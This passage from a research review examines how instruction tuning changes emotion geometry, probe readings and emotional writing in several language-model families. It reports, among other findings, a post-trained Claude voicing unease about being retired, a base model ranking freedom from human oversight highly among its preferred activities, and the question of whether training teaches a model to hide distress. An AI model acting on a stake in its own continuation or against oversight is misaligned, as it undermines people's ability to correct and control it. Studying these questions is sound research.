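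In tuned OLMo, every dataset had extreme distortion in at least a third of the layers. Reichman and colleagues suggest that tuning may have warped the model's local geometry. Distortion is a ratio, so it can also become very large when a few of the synthetic distances are close to zero. Stress gives more weight to large distances, which may explain why it improved in the same model.

Llama's drop in probe accuracy also depends on one dataset. Accuracy on the English tweets in that same collection fell from 55 to 11 percent, the level of random guessing among nine emotions. Accuracy on the collection's Spanish tweets also fell to 11 percent, and both OLMo models scored 11 percent on both sets. An error in the labels or the probes seems more likely than a real loss of emotion information. Tuned Llama beat base Llama on six of the other seven datasets.

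Reichman and colleagues made one direct comparison between base and tuned models. They ranked the nine emotions along each principal component in base and tuned Llama and correlated the two models' rankings. The average rank correlations were .73 for PC1, .82 for PC2 and .81 for PC3. With nine emotions, swapping two that are four places apart lowers a perfect correlation to .73. Rankings from different layers of base Llama correlated with one another at .87, .83 and .80, so only on PC1 was the correlation between base and tuned Llama clearly lower than the correlation between layers of the base model.

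PC1 looked like valence, so tuning may have changed the valence order slightly. But base Llama's rankings agreed about as well with those of base OLMo (.75, .86 and .77), a separately trained model. Hollowell similarly found that the Gemma 2 tuning pairs were no more alike than models of different sizes. Reichman and colleagues compared only the first three components and thought that arousal might be on the fourth, so their rankings do not show how tuning affected arousal.

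### Why the results differ

The results conflict most clearly on Gemma 2 9B, which both Keeman and Hollowell studied. Keeman's silhouette score fell by more than half after instruction tuning, while Hollowell's tables of cosines from before and after tuning were more than 99 percent similar. Both results can be correct because Keeman's score depends on the scatter among individual texts, which Hollowell removed almost entirely by averaging 1,200 stories per emotion. Clusters can therefore loosen while their centers stay in place.

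The two studies also took hidden states from different points in the text. Hollowell averaged them over most of a story. Keeman placed each text in a prompt that asked for its emotion, with two worked examples, and used the hidden state at the last token before the answer. That state reflects how the model is about to answer as well as what it has read. Tuning changes how models answer questions, so it could affect hidden states there more than those in the middle of a story.

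The number of emotions also matters, because eight emotions form far fewer pairs (28) than Anthropic's 171 do, and a probe can tell grief from ecstasy without a fine-grained layout. Keeman's emotions are also mostly intense, so they provide little contrast between high and low arousal. A study like this could miss compression along arousal even if its probes were far from perfect. Anthropic's set includes near-synonyms such as "afraid" and "scared", which would be much harder for a probe to separate, although their position on the circumplex is easy to estimate.

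These separation results neither contradict nor confirm a stable valence–arousal layout, but they show that both base and tuned models distinguish emotions well across several families. Outside Gemma 2, the main direct evidence about layout comes from Reichman and colleagues' rankings and Jeong's comparison of cosine tables for 21 emotions in five small model families. Neither source reports how valence and arousal axes matched to human ratings change with tuning.

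### Geometry at each training stage

Developers also combine tuning methods differently, which could produce real differences between model families. Testing this would require measuring emotion geometry after each stage of training, but no published study appears to have done so with separate instruction-tuning, preference-tuning and reinforcement-learning checkpoints.

The closest evidence is Li and colleagues' study of Tülu 3.1, in which effective rank rose during instruction tuning and preference tuning and fell during reinforcement learning. They measured the last token's hidden state in the final layer on general web text. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the shares of variance along the principal components, the effective rank is

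exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*)

This gives 1.65 for the four-emotion example, and halving arousal lowers the value to 1.25. But in a real model, instruction tuning could raise the overall rank without spreading the emotions out, by adding distinctions between kinds of request.

Li and colleagues suggest that rank rises during preference tuning because the formula for direct preference optimization, the method they studied, resembles that of contrastive learning. Contrastive learning trains networks to tell matching examples from non-matching ones, and earlier studies of image models had linked it to rising rank. If this explanation is right, the effect on emotion representations could depend on how the chosen answers differ from the rejected ones. Training on pairs that differ in warmth might move the representations of different emotions further apart, while pairs that differ only in factual accuracy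 might not affect them.

The fall in rank during reinforcement learning coincided with less varied solutions to math problems. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than the version before it when each had 16 attempts per problem, but the earlier version solved more when each had 256. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement learning narrows the range of approaches a model explores. The rewards came from automatic checks of the answers, so the result does not show that emotional range also narrows, or that rewarding an even tone would have the same effect.

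The Tülu checkpoints are public and all descend from the same base model. Researchers could run the same emotion stories through every checkpoint and compare the vectors at matching layers to see at which training stage any change in valence or arousal occurs.

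## Changes in how strongly emotion directions are active

Instruction tuning could change how a model handles a frightened or flattering user without changing its emotion vectors. To look for such changes, researchers use the same emotion vectors as fixed probes in the base and tuned models and measure how strongly each vector is active. This method assumes that both models share the same emotion geometry.

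### What a fixed probe reads

The two main studies cover Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the Gemma 2 family. Both took their probes from the tuned model and applied them to the base model as well. An emotion's reading on one text is the cosine between its vector *v* and the hidden state *h*. Averaged over *N* texts, the reading is

*r* = (1/*N*) Σ cos(*v*, *hᵢ*) = *v̂* · *u*

where *v̂* is the emotion vector scaled to length 1 and *u* is the average of the hidden states, each scaled to length 1. The 171 average readings are called the model's activation profile, and all of them are projections of the single vector *u*. If tuning changes *u*, each emotion's reading changes by the part of that difference that lies along its own vector.

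Related emotions tend to shift together because their vectors point in similar directions. A change that raises the reading for "gloomy" will usually also raise the reading for "sad", so a long list of rising emotions may reflect only one change.

Rises and falls across the 171 emotions also have to roughly cancel out. Researchers build the emotion vectors by subtracting the average over all emotions, so the vectors sum to zero, and so do any hidden state's projections onto them. The cosines sum only approximately to zero because the vectors differ in length. Fixed probes can therefore show that sadness rose relative to joy, but not whether a model became more or less emotional overall.

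### Claude before and after post-training

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote emotionally charged prompts like those AI assistants receive, along with neutral questions as controls. They measured how strongly emotion directions were active at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply. Activity at this token predicts activity during the reply, so it partly reflects the tone of the upcoming reply.

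The base and post-trained profiles correlated at .83 on the neutral prompts and .67 on the challenging ones, so they shared about 69 and 45 percent of their variance, respectively. The shifts caused by post-training correlated at .90 between the two kinds of prompt, though they were somewhat larger on the challenging ones. Sofroniew and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the readings in much the same way whatever the context.

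The choice of token may partly explain this consistency. Every prompt ends with the same colon, and tuning could add nearly the same vector to the hidden state there whatever the user wrote. The shifts may therefore reflect the assistant's default tone more than its reaction to a particular user.

Activation rose most for "brooding", "gloomy", "reflective" and "vulnerable", and fell most for "spiteful", "playful", "exuberant" and "enthusiastic". The table shows selected readings, averaged over all the prompts.

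| Emotion | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiastic | .0058 | −.0214 | −.0272 |
| Excited | .0017 | −.0192 | −.0209 |
| Serene | .0186 | .0409 | +.0223 |
| Calm | .0068 | .0108 | +.0040 |
| Nervous | −.0087 | .0031 | +.0118 |
| Spiteful | −.0055 | −.0359 | −.0304 |
| Brooding | −.0136 | .0267 | +.0403 |
| Depressed | .0076 | .0313 | +.0237 |
| Indifferent | .0045 | −.0106 | −.0151 |

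Sofroniew and colleagues describe this as a shift toward lower valence and lower arousal, which fits most but not all of the large changes. Such a shift should have had little effect on "serene", which is pleasant but calm, or "spiteful", which is unpleasant but high in arousal. However, "serene" rose and "spiteful" fell sharply. "Nervous" also rose, although it is high in arousal.

The readings spread out after post-training, whereas a shift toward neutrality would have moved them closer to zero. They ranged from −.028 ("annoyed") to .035 ("empathetic") in the base model and from −.044 ("impatient") to .050 ("empathetic") in the post-trained model. The reading for "indifferent" fell, while those for "compassionate" and "loving" rose. Some of the wider spread may arise because the probes came from the post-trained model and fit its hidden states better.

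The shifts grew from the early layers to the later ones, and the patterns in the two had little in common. Sofroniew and colleagues think this is because the later layers at the colon represent the tone of the planned reply, which post-training is likely to change.

### One question and two replies

Related emotions shift together, so an orderly list of rises and falls is weak evidence that the underlying change is about emotion. The model's replies are one way to check whether it is. One prompt was a question about how the model felt about the possibility that Anthropic could stop serving it, as the company had done with earlier models.

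The base model replied that it wasn't sure how it felt, had no strong sense of self-preservation and would accept the decision. The post-trained model replied that, if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". It compared being retired to the closing of a particular way of thinking.

The "docile" vector was highly active in both models just before they replied. In the post-trained model, "brooding" became strongly active, while "cheerful" and "self-confident" became less active. These activations match the replies. The base model's reply is more detached, while the post-trained model's is quiet and low in arousal but expresses more unease.

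The base and post-trained models showed a similar contrast when a user called the model "basically perfect". The base model said it was "flattered", while the post-trained model said such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. Readings for "happy", "excited" and "jubilant" were lower in the post-trained model, and those for "vulnerable", "uneasy" and "troubled" were higher.

Sofroniew and colleagues chose these examples because the readings changed a lot, so they do not show how often replies change this much. The base model described itself as an assistant that Anthropic had created to be "helpful, harmless, and honest". Its training text probably included material about Claude or similar assistants, so the comparison does not show how a model with no exposure to assistants would respond.

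Other training may produce a less gloomy result. *Emotion Probes*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for its later model Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model's readings on 450 questions about its own circumstances were less negative than those of earlier Claude models. This comparison is between finished assistants, so the difference could have arisen before post-training.

### Whether the probes keep their meaning

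Sofroniew and colleagues assumed, without testing, that the emotion directions had not changed, and they interpreted the shifts as changes in how the network connects concepts. In support, they cited the coherence of their results and earlier observations that representations in Sonnet 4.5 were stable across post-training.

The assumption matters because the readings are small. A cosine of .03 corresponds to an angle of about 88 degrees, so the hidden states are almost at right angles to the emotion vectors. The rise in "brooding", the largest, is a change of only 2.3 degrees. If the base model's own "brooding" vector were tilted that far from the probe toward that model's hidden states, it would have given the base model as high a reading as the post-trained model had.

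In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random rotation of 2.3 degrees would produce a far smaller shift. But a slight rotation toward a component shared by all the hidden states at the colon could produce the whole shift. It would affect every prompt in nearly the same way, so the .90 correlation does not rule it out.

The base and tuned layouts in Gemma 2 match closely, but their valence directions may still differ. Van der Ben and colleagues compared layers within single models and found that similar layouts can have different valence directions.

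The best support for the assumption comes from an experiment in which Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude to choose between pairs drawn from 64 activities, such as writing poetry or formatting data, and scored how strongly it preferred each one. They then added emotion vectors to the hidden states for some of the activities. In the post-trained model, adding "blissful" increased the preference for an activity and adding "hostile" reduced it. Across 35 emotions, the size of this effect correlated at .85 with how well the emotion's readings predicted preferences when no vector was added.

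When applied to the base model, the same vectors from the post-trained model gave a correlation of .87. The probes evidently function similarly in both models, at least for choices between activities and in the middle layers, where the researchers applied them. The directions could still differ by a few degrees between the models.

The experiment also shows that behavior can change much more than the readings do. Being "free from human oversight and monitoring" ranked in the upper half of the base model's preferences but near the bottom of the post-trained model's. The "hostile" reading for this activity barely changed after post-training, from .012 to .011, and the "blissful" reading fell only from .006 to about zero.

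Even a stable probe may respond to something other than emotion. Peiris (2026) argues in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* that emotion vectors may capture features of a situation, such as how few options remain, because people use emotional language to describe situations. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, adding vectors for negative emotions made the model stop and think before taking destructive actions, and so did adding vectors for personality traits such as perfectionism.

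If Peiris is right, the rise in "brooding" could mean that the post-trained model represents more of its conversations as calling for care. Peiris also points out that the probes cannot detect any change at right angles to all 171 vectors.

### Gemma 2 on neutral dialogues

Hollowell took similar readings from the three Gemma 2 pairs on 500 emotionally neutral dialogues. The base and tuned profiles correlated at .9967 in the 2B pair, .9993 in the 9B pair and .9987 in the 27B pair. Most of this agreement has little to do with emotion, although it looks much closer than the agreement in Claude.

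A model's hidden states on these dialogues nearly all point the same way, so their average, *u*, has a length of about .94 out of a possible 1. Every reading is a projection of *u*. If tuning leaves *u* almost unchanged, the profiles before and after tuning will match even if the models respond differently to the content of each dialogue.

To remove this shared component, Hollowell subtracted each model's mean hidden state before taking the cosines, a step called centering. The correlation between the base and tuned profiles was then .83 at 2B, −.12 at 9B and .95 at 27B.

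However, centering also removes the average activation along each emotion direction. It makes the hidden states average zero, so their average projection onto every emotion vector is also zero. The average cosines differ slightly from zero only because each hidden state is scaled to length 1. For example, three dialogues at −1, −1 and +2 along some direction average zero, but scaling them to length 1 gives −1, −1 and +1, which average −⅓.

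The centered profile therefore reflects lopsided variation among the dialogues rather than how active each emotion typically is. In Hollowell's data, centering cut the length of *u* from about .94 to about .02. Centering would also remove any constant vector that tuning added to every hidden state, and such a vector may account for most of Claude's shifts.

Because so little remains, a few dimensions can dominate the result. The 9B models have 3,584 dimensions, and leaving out the one that varied most across the dialogues raised their correlation from −.12 to .77. Leaving out the top 21 raised it to .96, an effect that none of 200 random sets of 21 produced. The negative correlation therefore does not mean that tuning reversed the readings throughout the 9B model. After Hollowell left out the top 21 dimensions, profiles from two halves of the dialogues correlated at .975 in the base model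 and .983 in the tuned one, so the small pattern that remains is not random.

To find which emotions shifted, Hollowell subtracted the base profile from the tuned one, using the uncentered readings. The 2B and 9B shifts correlated at .54, but the 27B shifts correlated with them at only .23 and .17. Tuning evidently did not change the readings the same way across the family.

In the 27B pair, the ten readings that fell most were mainly for guilt ("regretful", "remorseful", "guilty", "sorry", "self-critical") and wistfulness ("nostalgic", "reflective", "sentimental"). The ten that rose most included "resigned", "docile" and "indifferent", as well as "nervous", "anxious", "uneasy" and "unnerved".

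Some of these changes match Claude's. All four anxiety-related emotions rose in both models, as did "resigned" and "docile". But "reflective" was among the emotions that rose most in Claude, and "indifferent" fell. Across all 171 emotions, the correlation with Claude's changes was −.24 at 2B, .23 at 9B and .03 at 27B.

The pattern across layers also differed. In Claude, the shifts grew steadily from early to late layers. In the 2B pair, the average shift was .012 in the first third of the network, .013 in the middle third and .007 in the last. In the 27B pair, it fell from .014 to .011 and then rose to .015. But at every model size, as in Claude, the shifts in early layers had little in common with those in late layers.

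These differences cannot be attributed to the models, because the two studies measured different things:

- Sofroniew and colleagues used a single token at which the model is about to reply. Hollowell averaged over dialogue text from the 50th token onward, where the model is mostly processing what others have written.
- Hollowell's dialogues were all neutral, while many of the Claude prompts were about loneliness, flattery or the model's own future.
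- Hollowell used emotion vectors without first removing the components found in neutral text, so the general features of that text had more influence on the readings.

A tuned Gemma model could therefore process a neutral dialogue much like its base model but prepare a very different reply to an upset user. Applying both methods to the same pair of models would show how much of the disagreement comes from the measurements.

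### A prediction about guilt

Hollowell also tested whether the fall in guilt-related readings at 27B would recur on different text, using twelve short scenarios that each suggest an emotion without naming it. Before taking the measurements, Hollowell predicted that tuning would lower the readings for "regretful", "remorseful" and "guilty" (the main prediction), as well as for "self-critical" and "reflective".

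All five readings fell. The combined test of the three guilt-related emotions gave a one-sided *p* value of .056. If tuning had no effect, random variation among scenarios would produce a fall at least this large about 6 percent of the time. Hollowell had not set a threshold in advance, but adopted the usual .05 after seeing the result and counted the prediction as unsupported.

The small number of scenarios and the overlap among the emotions matter more than whether .056 is just above or below a threshold. The vectors for guilt and remorse are closely related, so the five decreases are not independent confirmations. Of the three main emotions, only "regretful" had a *p* value below .05 on its own, although "reflective" reached .004.

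The guilt-related emotions also no longer stood out. They ranked 35th, 56th and 58th among the 171 emotions by how far their readings fell. Only "jealous" and "nostalgic" were in the top ten on both kinds of text. There is some evidence that tuning lowers guilt-related readings in Gemma 2 27B, but little that it affects them more than the readings for many other emotions. In Claude, the readings for "regretful", "remorseful" and "guilty" all changed by less than 0.002.

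### Reinforcement learning and a functional welfare axis

Fixed-probe comparisons show the combined effect of all the tuning methods. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, isolated the effect of reinforcement learning by training several language models on a maze designed to have no emotional content. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, describes the setup for one of them, a small tuned Qwen3 model. The model moved through a grid by exchanging text messages with the maze program. Each tile held one of three emoji, one of which gave a reward, another a penalty, and the third a very small penalty per step.

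The emoji showed office items, such as a ruler and a receipt. The results held when Han and colleagues swapped which emoji brought the reward and which brought the penalty. After training, they extracted one vector from moves that led to the reward and another from moves that led to the penalty, much as other researchers extract emotion vectors from stories. The two vectors pointed in nearly opposite directions.

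The penalty vector favored tokens related to failure and impossibility and aligned with the vectors for negative emotions. Adding it to a model's hidden states made the model describe its own state more negatively and backtrack more while solving problems. Outside the maze, on math and general knowledge questions, hidden states lay further toward the reward end of the line between the reward and penalty vectors when the model's answer was correct, even among answers given with similar confidence.

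Vectors extracted in the same way before the maze training showed little emotional structure, because the models had not yet learned to treat one emoji as better than another. But adding the trained models' vectors to models without maze training had the same effects on mood and backtracking. The training had apparently linked the emoji to a direction that the models already used.

Han and colleagues call this direction a functional welfare axis, meaning an estimate of how well or badly things are going relative to the model's goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything. In the conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, they conclude that the representation already exists in the base model. In an earlier replication on base Gemma 2 27B, Hollowell cited their evidence from a base Qwen3 model as a reason to expect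 emotion geometry to persist after tuning.

The maze shows how tuning could change the readings without creating new emotion directions. It also suggests that rewards unrelated to tone, such as those for correct code, could affect a valence-like direction. Something similar may happen in Claude's training. In transcripts of its reinforcement learning tasks, Sofroniew and colleagues found the "frustrated" vector active when a program's interface did not respond as expected, and the "panicked" vector active when the data seemed contradictory. But most of the strong emotion readings in these transcripts came from emotional text that the model was reading or had been asked to write.

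It is less certain that the axis represents valence. Williams argues that current experiments do not adequately separate valence from preferences, judgments that something is good or bad, or role-play. A direction for "this attempt has failed" could produce many of the same results without representing unpleasantness. The maze provides no evidence about arousal. It also doesn't explain why Claude's readings became gloomier, since a direction that follows success and failure could move either way depending on the task.

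## Emotional output of base and tuned models

A change in how strongly an emotion direction activates may not affect the text a model writes, so researchers also have to measure the text. Fiction by tuned models is less emotional than fiction by their base models, which fits the usual expectation that instruction tuning makes text emotionally flatter. But tuned Gemma 3 expresses more distress than its base model when it repeatedly fails at a task.

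### A fair comparison and three meanings of "flat"

A base model isn't trained to take turns in a conversation, so researchers have to supply the start of the text they want to compare. Base and tuned models can both continue the opening of a story, but the tuned model usually gets an instruction to do so, which may affect the tone. If researchers instead supply the first words of an assistant's reply, the base model will continue in that voice, but those words already suggest how emotional the reply should be.

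"Flat" can also mean different things:

- **Lower intensity.** The model expresses milder emotions or writes more neutral sentences. Researchers measure this with a classifier that labels each sentence, a second language model that rates each reply, or a regressor, a model trained on human ratings to estimate valence and arousal.
- **Narrower range.** The model's texts differ less from one another in emotion. Three replies with arousal scores of 0, .5 and 1 have the same average as three that all score .5, but the second set has no range. Researchers can measure the spread of the scores, or how far they move when the request changes.
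- **Fewer first-person claims.** The model attributes feelings to itself less often, though it may still write very emotional characters. Scoring this requires separating what the model says about itself from role-play.

Arousal is harder to score than valence, as in the word ratings. In *VIBE* (2026), a benchmark of how language models describe people and other subjects, pairs of human annotators agreed at .80 on valence but only .50 on arousal.

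### Less conflict and surprise in fiction

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, compared four successive checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B: the base model and the versions after instruction tuning, preference tuning, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. They cut human-written stories at four points, from 40 to 90 percent of the way through, and had each checkpoint write five continuations from each point. The stories came from *The New Yorker*; Tell Me a Story, a set by recruited writers; and StoryStar, a site where anyone can publish.

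A classifier then gave each sentence one emotion label. The table shows the percentage of sentences labeled as conflict or as surprise and curiosity.

| Author of the continuation | *The New Yorker* | Tell Me a Story | StoryStar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 41.0% | 26.5% | 23.2% |
| Base model | 79.2% | 44.9% | 33.4% |
| After instruction tuning | 36.6% | 24.3% | 25.5% |
| After preference tuning | 22.0% | 20.3% | 18.4% |
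| After reinforcement learning | 20.7% | 19.5% | 17.3% |

The base model was more emotional than the human authors on this measure, and the final model was less so. In the *New Yorker* continuations, neutral sentences rose from 13 percent in the base model to 45 percent in the final one, compared with 29 percent in the human text. Li, Zhu and colleagues say that tuning moved each of these measures further from the human level. Their figures support this only for neutral sentences, and only narrowly. Conflict was 27 points above the human level in the base model and 12 points below it in the final one, so tuning brought it closer.

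The range of emotional levels also narrowed. Human authors' percentages differ by about 18 points between *The New Yorker* and StoryStar. The base model's differed by 46 points and the final model's by only 3, so the final model wrote at nearly the same emotional level whatever kind of story it was continuing.

The base model received only the story, while the tuned checkpoints also received an instruction in a chat template. To measure its effect, the researchers gave the same instruction to the base model as plain text. The percentage fell from 79% to 69% for *The New Yorker* and hardly changed for the other two sources, so the wording of the instruction explains only a small part of the drop. This control did not include the chat template.

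Sentence length is a more serious problem. The base model's *New Yorker* continuations averaged about 41 words per sentence, compared with 15 in the final model and 16 in the human text. The classifier gives each sentence a single label, and a longer sentence has more room for emotional content. The base model's sentences were also longest for *The New Yorker*, where its percentage was highest, and shortest for StoryStar, where it was lowest. The researchers adjusted for the number of sentences when they compared the final model with human authors, but they reported no adjusted results for the base model.

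The drop during preference tuning is therefore better evidence than the larger drop before it. The checkpoints before and after preference tuning used the same template, and their sentences were almost equally long for Tell Me a Story and StoryStar. The percentage still fell by 4 points for one of these story sets and 7 for the other. Reinforcement learning lowered it by only about one more point.

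The pattern extends beyond OLMo. For *New Yorker* stories, the percentage fell from 68 to 39 in Qwen2.5 32B, from 68 to 35 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 55 to 33 in Gemma 3 12B. It also fell for the other two sources. These comparisons include only the base and finished versions of each model, so they cannot show which stage of tuning caused the drop.

Sadness and warmth stayed fairly stable after instruction tuning, while other emotions declined. This pattern fits a loss of arousal better than a loss of valence, and Li, Zhu and colleagues describe the emotions that declined as high in arousal. But they did not score arousal, and curiosity, which declined, can be quite calm. The classifier also chose the correct category out of four for only 66 percent of test sentences.

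### More distress in Gemma, less in Qwen and OLMo

In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) studied how models write about themselves, rather than about fictional characters, when they fail. They gave models tasks such as impossible number puzzles and rejected every answer. Claude Sonnet 4 rated each reply for frustration from 0 to 10. An apology for repeated failure scores 1 or 2, a statement of deep frustration 3 or 4, and an incoherent breakdown 9 or 10. A second model's ratings correlated with Claude's at .79.

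In the tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, the average score rose from 1.5 on the first turn to 5.5 on the eighth. More than 70 percent of its eight-turn conversations reached a score of 5 or higher, compared with less than 1 percent for every model outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families. *Gemma Gets Help* (Shah) extended the test to 20 turns of neutral rejection and found that Gemma's frustration kept rising and then stayed high.

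To compare base and tuned models, Soligo and colleagues cut off 20 highly frustrated replies from tuned Gemma, some after 20 tokens, before any emotion appeared, and others at the first emotional words. Claude paraphrased these openings so that Gemma's style would not favor Gemma. The base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen2.5 32B and OLMo 32B then wrote 50 continuations of each opening.

The three base models had similar frustration scores on number puzzles, averaging no higher than 1.5. On text questions, 14 percent of base OLMo's continuations scored 5 or higher, compared with 8 percent for base Gemma and 5 percent for base Qwen. Tuning lowered frustration in Qwen and OLMo but raised it in Gemma. When the opening was still neutral, 6 percent of tuned Gemma's continuations became highly frustrated, compared with 2 percent for base Gemma and none for tuned Qwen or OLMo.

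These results come from only 20 original replies, all chosen because Gemma had become frustrated in them. Openings taken from these replies may suit Gemma better than the other models, even after paraphrasing. The results are good evidence that tuning does not always reduce expressed distress, but they do not show how often each base model would become distressed in an ordinary conversation. The frustration scale covers only negative emotion, so a high score does not mean Gemma has a wide emotional range.

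Instruction tuning can evidently make a model family less emotional in one kind of writing and more emotional in another. It reduced conflict and surprise in Gemma 3 12B's fiction but increased the distress that Gemma 3 27B expressed about its own failures. These are models of different sizes, and nobody has yet shown both effects in a single model.

The cause of Gemma's distress is unknown because Google has not released the details of its tuning or the intermediate checkpoints. In an online discussion of the paper, Soligo suggested that a tuned model might revert to its base model's behavior when frustrated, and proposed studying why OLMo's tuning is so effective at preventing distress.

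### Removing the distress, inside and out

Soligo and colleagues then reduced the distress in Gemma's replies with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference tuning. They trained it on 280 pairs of replies to number puzzles, with the calm reply in each pair preferred over the frustrated one. The share of replies scoring 5 or higher fell from 35 percent to 0.3 percent across all the tests, including those with no puzzles. Instruction tuning on 650 calm replies did not work. Scores on a test of emotional understanding did not fall after DPO, so the model evidently retained information about the emotions it had stopped expressing.

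The extra training made tuned Gemma much less likely to start an extremely frustrated passage, but the model still often continued one. When the researchers had it continue replies that were already extremely frustrated, 38 percent of its continuations scored 5 or higher. This was lower than for tuned Gemma before the extra training and about the same as for the base model.

Training against distress could also teach a model to hide it, so Soligo and colleagues looked for signs of emotion inside the network. In one experiment, preference tuning only layers 30 to 35 worked nearly as well as tuning all of them, while tuning only the layers from 40 onward had little effect. This suggests that the training changed more than the final choice of words, since adjusting the late layers should have been enough for that.

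The other experiment measured internal signals directly. The researchers sorted about 1,200 tokens from Gemma's vocabulary into six basic emotions. They multiplied hidden states by the output matrix to score each token, as Hollowell did with emotion vectors, and averaged the scores for each emotion. They then expressed each emotion's score in standard deviations from its average on ordinary conversations.

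When both versions of the model processed the same frustrated replies from twelve conversations, negative emotion signals peaked at about 1.5 standard deviations above average before preference tuning and about 0.5 after it. In the original tuned model, these signals were already high 20 to 40 tokens before the first emotional words.

The internal signs of distress therefore fell along with the expressed distress, which is evidence against simple masking in this model. However, this method detects an emotion only if the hidden state favors words for it. It would miss a representation of frustration that affected the reply in some other way. Soligo and colleagues also acknowledge that hidden emotions are hard to detect reliably when the only available check is the sentiment of the text. The readings also do not show whether the preference tuning changed the angles between Gemma's emotion vectors.

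### Six checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B

A model's answers can also become less varied without changing how it characterizes each emotion. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2026) provides evidence of this from six checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B. The test used 270 everyday scenarios covering 15 named emotions. On a scale from 1 to 11, each checkpoint answered 17 questions about each scenario, such as how pleasant the situation was and how much effort it took.

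Base models are poor at following answer formats, so the researchers used the most probable of the 11 possible answers as a model's rating, rather than the number it wrote. They then divided the distance between the ratings for different emotions by how much the ratings for a single emotion varied between scenarios. This separation ratio is high when emotions form tight, distinct groups.

| Checkpoint | What the training added | Effect on the ratings |
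|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | General text | Emotions closer together than in human ratings, with little variation within each |
| Midtraining | Text heavy in reasoning | Largest increase in separation |
| Base model | Longer passages of text | Separation already established |
| Instruction tuning | Example answers | No meaningful change |
| Preference tuning | Preferred and rejected answers | No meaningful change |
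| Reinforcement learning | Checked math, code and instructions | No meaningful change |

The main change had already happened in the model that developers release as "base", so researchers who compare only that model with its tuned version would miss it.

Tuning did make the model more decisive. The researchers measured this with the entropy of the 11 probabilities,

*H* = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*

which they rescaled to a standard range. Entropy is highest when all the answers are equally likely and zero when one answer is certain. Suppose a base model gives a probability of .4 to a pleasantness rating of 8 and divides the rest among the other ratings, while its tuned version gives .95 to 8. The most probable rating is the same, but the base model's answers will vary much more when researchers sample them repeatedly.

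This kind of narrowing would make output less varied without moving the emotions relative to one another. It is compatible with Hollowell's finding that tuning barely changes the geometry in Gemma 2, though ratings and hidden states are different kinds of evidence. The ratings also provide little information about arousal, which none of the questions measured directly, and none about the emotions the model would express in its own writing.

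### Asking for a particular valence and arousal

Preference tuning can also make a model's emotional tone easier to control. *VA-DPO* (Kim, 2026) trained the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B to write replies with a requested valence and arousal, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The model wrote eight replies to each request, and a regressor estimated their valence and arousal. Kim then paired replies when one was clearly closer to the target than the other, and used DPO to favor the closer one.

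With DPO, the average distance from the target fell to .092, compared with .138 when Kim only stated the target in the prompt. The correlation between requested and measured valence rose from .80 to .93, and for arousal it rose from .46 to .75. Instruction tuning on example sentences reduced the distance only to .131. A second regressor, not used in training, also ranked the DPO model first. However, a separate language model judged the DPO model's replies less relevant, at 3.1 out of 5 compared with 3.7.

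DPO was also used for the opposite purpose, to make Gemma's output calmer. Preference tuning can make a model's emotional output flatter or more responsive, depending on which replies the developers prefer.

Better control does not mean that the model reaches extremes. Kim and Khalid (2026), in *You Can't Prefer Emotions You Don't Sample*, used the same recipe and measured how far the replies moved as the requested valence went from −1 to 1. If *t* is the requested value and *y* the measured one, the gain is the slope of the line that best fits them,

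gain = Σ (*t* − *t̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / Σ (*t* − *t̄*)²

where *t̄* and *ȳ* are the averages. A model that follows requests exactly has a gain of 1. Llama's gain was .26 for valence and .13 for arousal. When asked for the highest possible valence, it produced replies that averaged only about .19. Yet requested and measured valence correlated at .94, because a correlation ignores scale. Kim's earlier results looked so good partly because most of the test targets were close to neutral.

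Kim and Khalid attribute the shortfall to a lack of extreme replies to train on, since DPO can only favor replies that the model has written. Even the most extreme reply to each request averaged only .22 from neutral in valence and .13 in arousal. To test this explanation, they requested extreme emotions more often, increased the number of sampled replies to 16, and made the sampling more random. Gain for valence rose to .40, but gain for arousal averaged only .14 and varied widely between training runs. In Qwen3 8B, the same changes gave gains of .44 for valence and .25 for arousal.

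The explanation is plausible, but Kim and Khalid changed all three settings together in their main test, so they cannot tell how much each contributed. Their regressor was trained on mostly neutral sentences and is much less accurate for arousal than for valence. Such a regressor tends to give scores too close to neutral, so the replies may have been more intense than the measured gain suggests.

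The model that wrote Kim and Khalid's candidate replies had already been instruction-tuned, although they call it the base model. Their results therefore do not show that tuning made extreme replies rare. Base OLMo's emotional fiction suggests that a true base model might write more intense replies, but nobody has tested this.

### What has been compared and what has been assumed

No published study appears to have scored both the valence and the arousal of free text from a base model and its tuned version. *Don't Get Too Excited* (2025) scored both in text from 12 openly available models asked to simulate emotions, but used all of them in conversational mode. *VIBE* scored six models, all instruction-tuned. The direct evidence about tuning therefore comes from emotion labels and distress ratings, which do not place text on the circumplex.

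| Form of flattening | Models compared before and after tuning | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Less conflict and surprise in fiction | OLMo 3 32B, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B | Shown in all four, though sentence length may exaggerate it in OLMo |
| Smaller emotional differences between kinds of story | OLMo 3 32B | Shown |
| Less distress after failure | Qwen2.5 32B, OLMo 32B, Gemma 3 27B | Shown in Qwen and OLMo, reversed in Gemma |
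| Less varied ratings of emotional situations | OLMo 3 7B | More decisive answers, with no change in the most probable ones |
| Weak response to requests for intense emotion | None | Shown in tuned Llama and Qwen, but not traced to instruction tuning |
| Fewer first-person claims of emotion | None | Assumed |
| Lower arousal or less extreme valence in free text | None | Assumed |

Tuning may not reduce first-person claims about emotion in some models. Tuned Gemma produces many when it fails, and post-trained Claude expressed more unease about itself than its base model did in examples that Sofroniew and colleagues chose for their large activation shifts. Measuring the number of these claims separately from their intensity would show whether tuned models make fewer of them or only express them more calmly.

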